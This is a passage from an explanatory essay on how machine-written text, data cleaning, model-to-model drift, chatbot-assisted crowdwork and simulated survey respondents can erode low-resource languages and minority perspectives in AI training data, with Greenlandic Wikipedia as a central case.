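At Meta, user data helped correct a model that served Hindi speakers poorly. The company's AI characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and Nie and colleagues found that a reward model was favouring the English replies. They collected examples of the failure from user traffic and added preference data to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. Feedback from a poorly served group can therefore improve a model if the developer looks for the problem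 while people are still reporting or encountering it. However, Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and a language with 5,000 would produce far fewer failures to notice.

To find out whether losing users is making a model worse, a developer could track each language's error rate, user retention and share of the training data from one release to the next. It would have to measure errors on speech or text from people it recruits separately. If it tested only on current users, a language's error rate could fall because the users who experienced the most errors had left.

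## When model-written text replaces a community's own

A click on a feedback button reaches only the company that runs the model, but any developer can collect model-written text that people post on the open web. In English, these pages are added to an enormous amount of human writing, but in a language with few writers online, they can outnumber the pages written by people.

### Wikipedia editions that few speakers write

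Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but in two decades only one or two Greenlanders contributed to its Wikipedia edition, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators, first experimental ones and later tools such as Google Translate, often produced nonsense that the only active administrator had to keep finding and deleting. In September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the edition, partly because such text could harm the language.

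Eurac Research's *Greenland* calls the danger a "doom loop". It works like this:

1. Someone who doesn't speak Greenlandic puts an article through a translator and posts the result, unable to see the mistakes.
2. The page stays up, because hardly any speakers are there to correct it.
3. Developers copy the page into their training data, since Wikipedia can be one of the largest collections of Greenlandic text online.
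4. The next translator learns the mistakes as if Greenlanders wrote that way, and the next outsider posts its output.

The first two steps are common elsewhere. In September 2025 Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of articles were uncorrected machine translations. Those figures are the editors' impressions rather than counts. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

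Automated Wikipedia articles are older than chatbots. In *Machines in the Margins*, Reeves and Simperl (2025) report that software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that a single user generated over a million in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

There is also good evidence for the third step. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a public training collection covering 101 languages. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were Hebrew texts that software had mislabeled as Yiddish. Counting documents would therefore overstate the amount of real Yiddish by at least a factor of two.

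Evidence for the last step is less direct. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on translated web pages may repeat the patterns in those pages. But a researcher would need a machine translator's training data to trace one mistake from a Greenlandic page into the translator and back, and companies rarely share that data.

Closing a Wikipedia edition stops new pages but doesn't remove the copies developers already have. Larger editions have more people to check translations but still have trouble with them. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that editors restricted paid contributors whose AI translations had added invented material. English Wikipedia banned AI-written article text in March 2026 but still allows machine translation from other editions.

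### What cleaning removes

Developers can try to remove the bad pages before training. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran simple filters over every Wikipedia edition except English. The filters deleted characters from the wrong writing system, then exact copies of articles, then near copies. This removed about 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because many deleted articles were short templates with a few words changed. Cebuano, a Philippine language with one of the largest editions, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. In Yorùbá, many of the deleted pages contained only the word for "reference".

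A small edition can still be good. Among the languages with the least data for language technology, 113 had editions in the group from which the filters removed the least.

Tatariya and colleagues tested whether the deleted text had been useful by training small models in 50 languages on the full and the cleaned editions, then measuring how well the models recognised the topic of a text. Most scores hardly changed, though Cebuano's improved by 12%. Scores were much lower on average when the researchers instead deleted articles at random until the same amount was left, so the filters had mostly removed text of little value.

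Acehnese, from Indonesia, was an exception. Its edition had only 13,000 articles, and cleaning removed more than half of them. A model trained from scratch on the remaining articles scored 0.12 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained on the uncleaned edition. But when the researchers adapted a model already trained on other languages to Acehnese, cleaning raised the score by 0.08. Repetitive text may therefore help a model that has no other source but harm one already trained on a lot of other text.

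These three filters would not have protected Greenlandic, because a page of nonsense passes all of them if it resembles no other page. A model can also recognise that an article is about geography without being able to write a correct sentence. Software for detecting machine translation is also unreliable. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained on one subject or translator often fail on others, particularly in languages with little data.

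### How rare words disappear by chance

Even fluent, correct machine text can reduce variety if models keep learning from one another's output. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, describes this with a model borrowed from population genetics. In each generation, part of the existing text stays and a program writes the rest by sampling from what is there:

new share = (1 − α) × old share + α × K/M

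Here α is the fraction of the text that the program replaces, M is the number of words it samples, and K is how many of them are the rare form.

Suppose 2% of the writers who mention potatoes use a dialect word for them. On average, 2% of the sampled mentions will use it too, so its expected share never changes. But the actual share moves up or down a little with each round of sampling, and nothing returns it to 2%. Eventually it reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, because there is no variety left to sample. Since the expected share is still 2%, the word has a 2% chance of becoming universal and a 98% chance of disappearing.

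The 98% figure doesn't measure how soon this happens. If the program replaces all the text each time, the average wait is about 0.2 × M generations. That is roughly ten generations if the texts mention potatoes 50 times, 200 for 1,000 mentions, and 200,000 for a million. Chance alone therefore seriously threatens a language with a few thousand web pages but hardly threatens English, except for its rarest words. A word that occurs only once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation, however large the collection is.

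Real models can also favour common forms systematically, for example when preference tuning amplifies a majority's taste, and a larger collection does not prevent that. Even if each model uses the dialect word only 10% less often than its training text does, the word's share falls from 2% to about 0.7% in ten generations.

Fresh human text changes the outcome, because people who still use the word keep putting it back. Suppose a tenth of each generation's text comes from people who use it 2% of the time:

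| Each generation's text | Share of the dialect word in the long run |
|---|---|
| All machine-written, no bias | 0% (98% chance) or 100% (2% chance) |
| All machine-written, 10% bias against the word | Almost certainly 0% |
| 10% human, no bias | Varies around 2% |
| 10% human, 10% bias against the word | Varies around 1% |

If the models had no bias, human writers would bring the word back to about 1.3% within ten generations, even if it had vanished. A modest but steady supply of human writing therefore prevents permanent loss, although it may not restore the word's full share.

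Riis proves that if programs publish what they generate without selection, the text drifts towards patterns that a program with a short memory could produce. Publication rules that reward quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer patterns. A native speaker who rejects bad pages and keeps unusual good ones applies such a rule, while a filter that prefers typical text does the opposite. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, rare three-word sequences disappeared and the program used more generic phrases. Riis's programs choose each word based on the few before it, so the results show how the process works but not how fast it would change the output of a current language model.

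### When people start to write like the model

So far the human writers have kept their own habits. But people who use a model to draft and polish their text may come to write more like it. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this by treating each person's eventual style as a mixture:

eventual style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

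λ measures how strongly the writer conforms to the model. Suppose 10% of writers would use a dialect word 60% of the time, and the rest would never use it. With λ at 0.5, the equations give these results:

| Writing assistant | Dialect writers' use of the word | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% |
| Same for everyone, never uses the word | 30% | 0% |
| Same for everyone, retrained on all writers equally | 33% | 3% |
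| Personal, with 80% of retraining from the user's own text | 51% | 1% |

Retraining a shared assistant on everyone's writing keeps overall use of the word from being halved, but the gap between the two groups still shrinks from 60 to 30 percentage points, as it does with the fixed assistant. Personal assistants preserve much more of the gap. Thejaswi and colleagues compare the same three arrangements in simulations and also find that they lead to different levels of variety. They show that people may conform too much because a writer gains from sounding clear and fluent, while part of the value of her distinctive style goes to other people.

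Some evidence suggests that real text changes in this direction. Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, cites research on more than 880,000 texts. When language models rewrote the texts, they preserved the main content but weakened clues to the writers' identities. Chang, who studies the Hakka language in Taiwan, cautions that such findings do not prove that AI is causing minority languages to decline. The supply of human text could also shrink if speakers switch to a dominant language because AI tools work better in it.

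### Crowdworkers who answer with a chatbot

A developer who pays people to write new text may get a chatbot's text instead. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 reported seeing answers from language models. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. More than half of the 44 had excluded suspect answers, but six had kept some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

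The 44% is a share of researchers. The best measurement of the share of answers comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the platform Prolific with the times of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of the submissions were AI-assisted. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and even they used ChatGPT on only about 6% of their submissions.

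Researchers paid for 99.6% of the submissions that workers completed with ChatGPT's help, including all 60 in which the instructions were known to forbid AI. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text, but more than half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, rating or other short answer. The true rate of AI use could be higher than 1%, because most of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the study did not have. It could also be lower, because everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly.

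Participants may use language models far more on some crowdsourcing platforms than on others. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and recorded their typing and pasting. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of using a language model, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers a model had written, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but also lowered the quality of the data.

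This difference matters a great deal to a small group. In the earlier pooled-ratings example, only 10% of group 2 preferred response A, but the tuned model produced it 96% of the time. If that model supplied 1% of group 2's ratings, the group's apparent support for A would be 11%. At 80%, it would be 79%, and the developer would conclude that the minority agreed with the majority.

The workers in both studies lived in rich, mainly English-speaking countries, so the figures may not apply to someone hired to write in Hausa or Greenlandic. If workers submit answers from a chatbot that writes the language badly, the new data will contain the mistakes it was meant to correct.

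### Language models in place of respondents

Some researchers ask a language model, instead of crowdworkers, to answer as a person of a given age, country or political outlook. This is appealing for groups that are expensive to recruit, but the simulated people come from the same model, so a thousand of them do not provide as much independent evidence as a thousand interviews.

Simulated people resemble one another too much. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated versions of real people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 measures. *SimBench* (2025) found that models are worse at simulating particular demographic groups than whole populations, although it chose questions on which groups differed most.

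*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) appears to contradict the idea that models flatten groups. In a US survey, people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in simulated answers those views explained 60% to 69%. The paper concludes that models caricature groups instead of blurring the differences between them.

Both descriptions can be right, because variation between groups is separate from variation within them. Suppose differences between political groups contribute 1 unit of variance and differences within groups contribute 9. Politics then explains 10% of the total. If the simulated members of each group are so alike that the variance within groups falls to 0.5, politics explains 1/1.5, or 67%, even though the groups are no further apart.

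The variation that simulated respondents lack is often what a developer needs to know about a minority. If every simulated disabled respondent objected to the story about the blind woman and her coffee, for example, the developer would not learn that two thirds of the real participants did not object. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that replacing people with simulated respondents may reinforce stereotypes. Simulated respondents can still help a developer find confusing questions before a survey, as long as real members of the group then answer it.

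### When synthetic data helps a small language

For many languages, developers who don't use synthetic text would realistically have almost no text to work with. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages lack support on mainstream devices and software. People who can't type their language on a phone can't easily write web pages in it, so developers who use only human-written text might never build the tools that would let these people write more.

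Some kinds of synthetic data are safer than others. To train a translator from English into Greenlandic, a developer can take sentences that Greenlanders wrote, have a machine translate them into English, and train the new translator to turn the English back into the original Greenlandic. The machine's mistakes are then mainly in the English input, and the system learns to write Greenlandic from human text. If the developer instead machine-translates English sentences into Greenlandic, the system learns to reproduce the machine's mistakes in Greenlandic.

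Human text is especially important in the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained further on Greek reasoning examples that a commercial language model had written. The researchers had the same commercial model translate a set of school maths problems into Greek, and kept 250 problems translated by people as a check:

| Model | Problems translated by people | Problems translated by the commercial model |
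|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| After training on reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% |

The extra training seemed to help on the machine translations, but the original model scored 2 points higher on the human ones. With only 250 problems, that difference could be chance. The extra training had adapted the model to the commercial model's style of Greek, which gave it an advantage on that model's translations.

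A native speaker can also check the synthetic text before training begins. If she reads 300 random sentences and finds no serious mistakes, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the sentences contain one she would recognise. At one minute per sentence, this takes five hours. But one reader may accept text that uses her region's words in place of another's, so the developer needs readers from several dialects and age groups. Chang argues that the community should also have the authority to correct the output and decide on its reuse, since a sentence can be accurate but culturally wrong.

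The developer should then label the synthetic sentences and keep them separate from the human-written ones. Later developers will need those labels to exclude the synthetic text, because machine-translation detectors are least reliable in the languages that such text could harm most.
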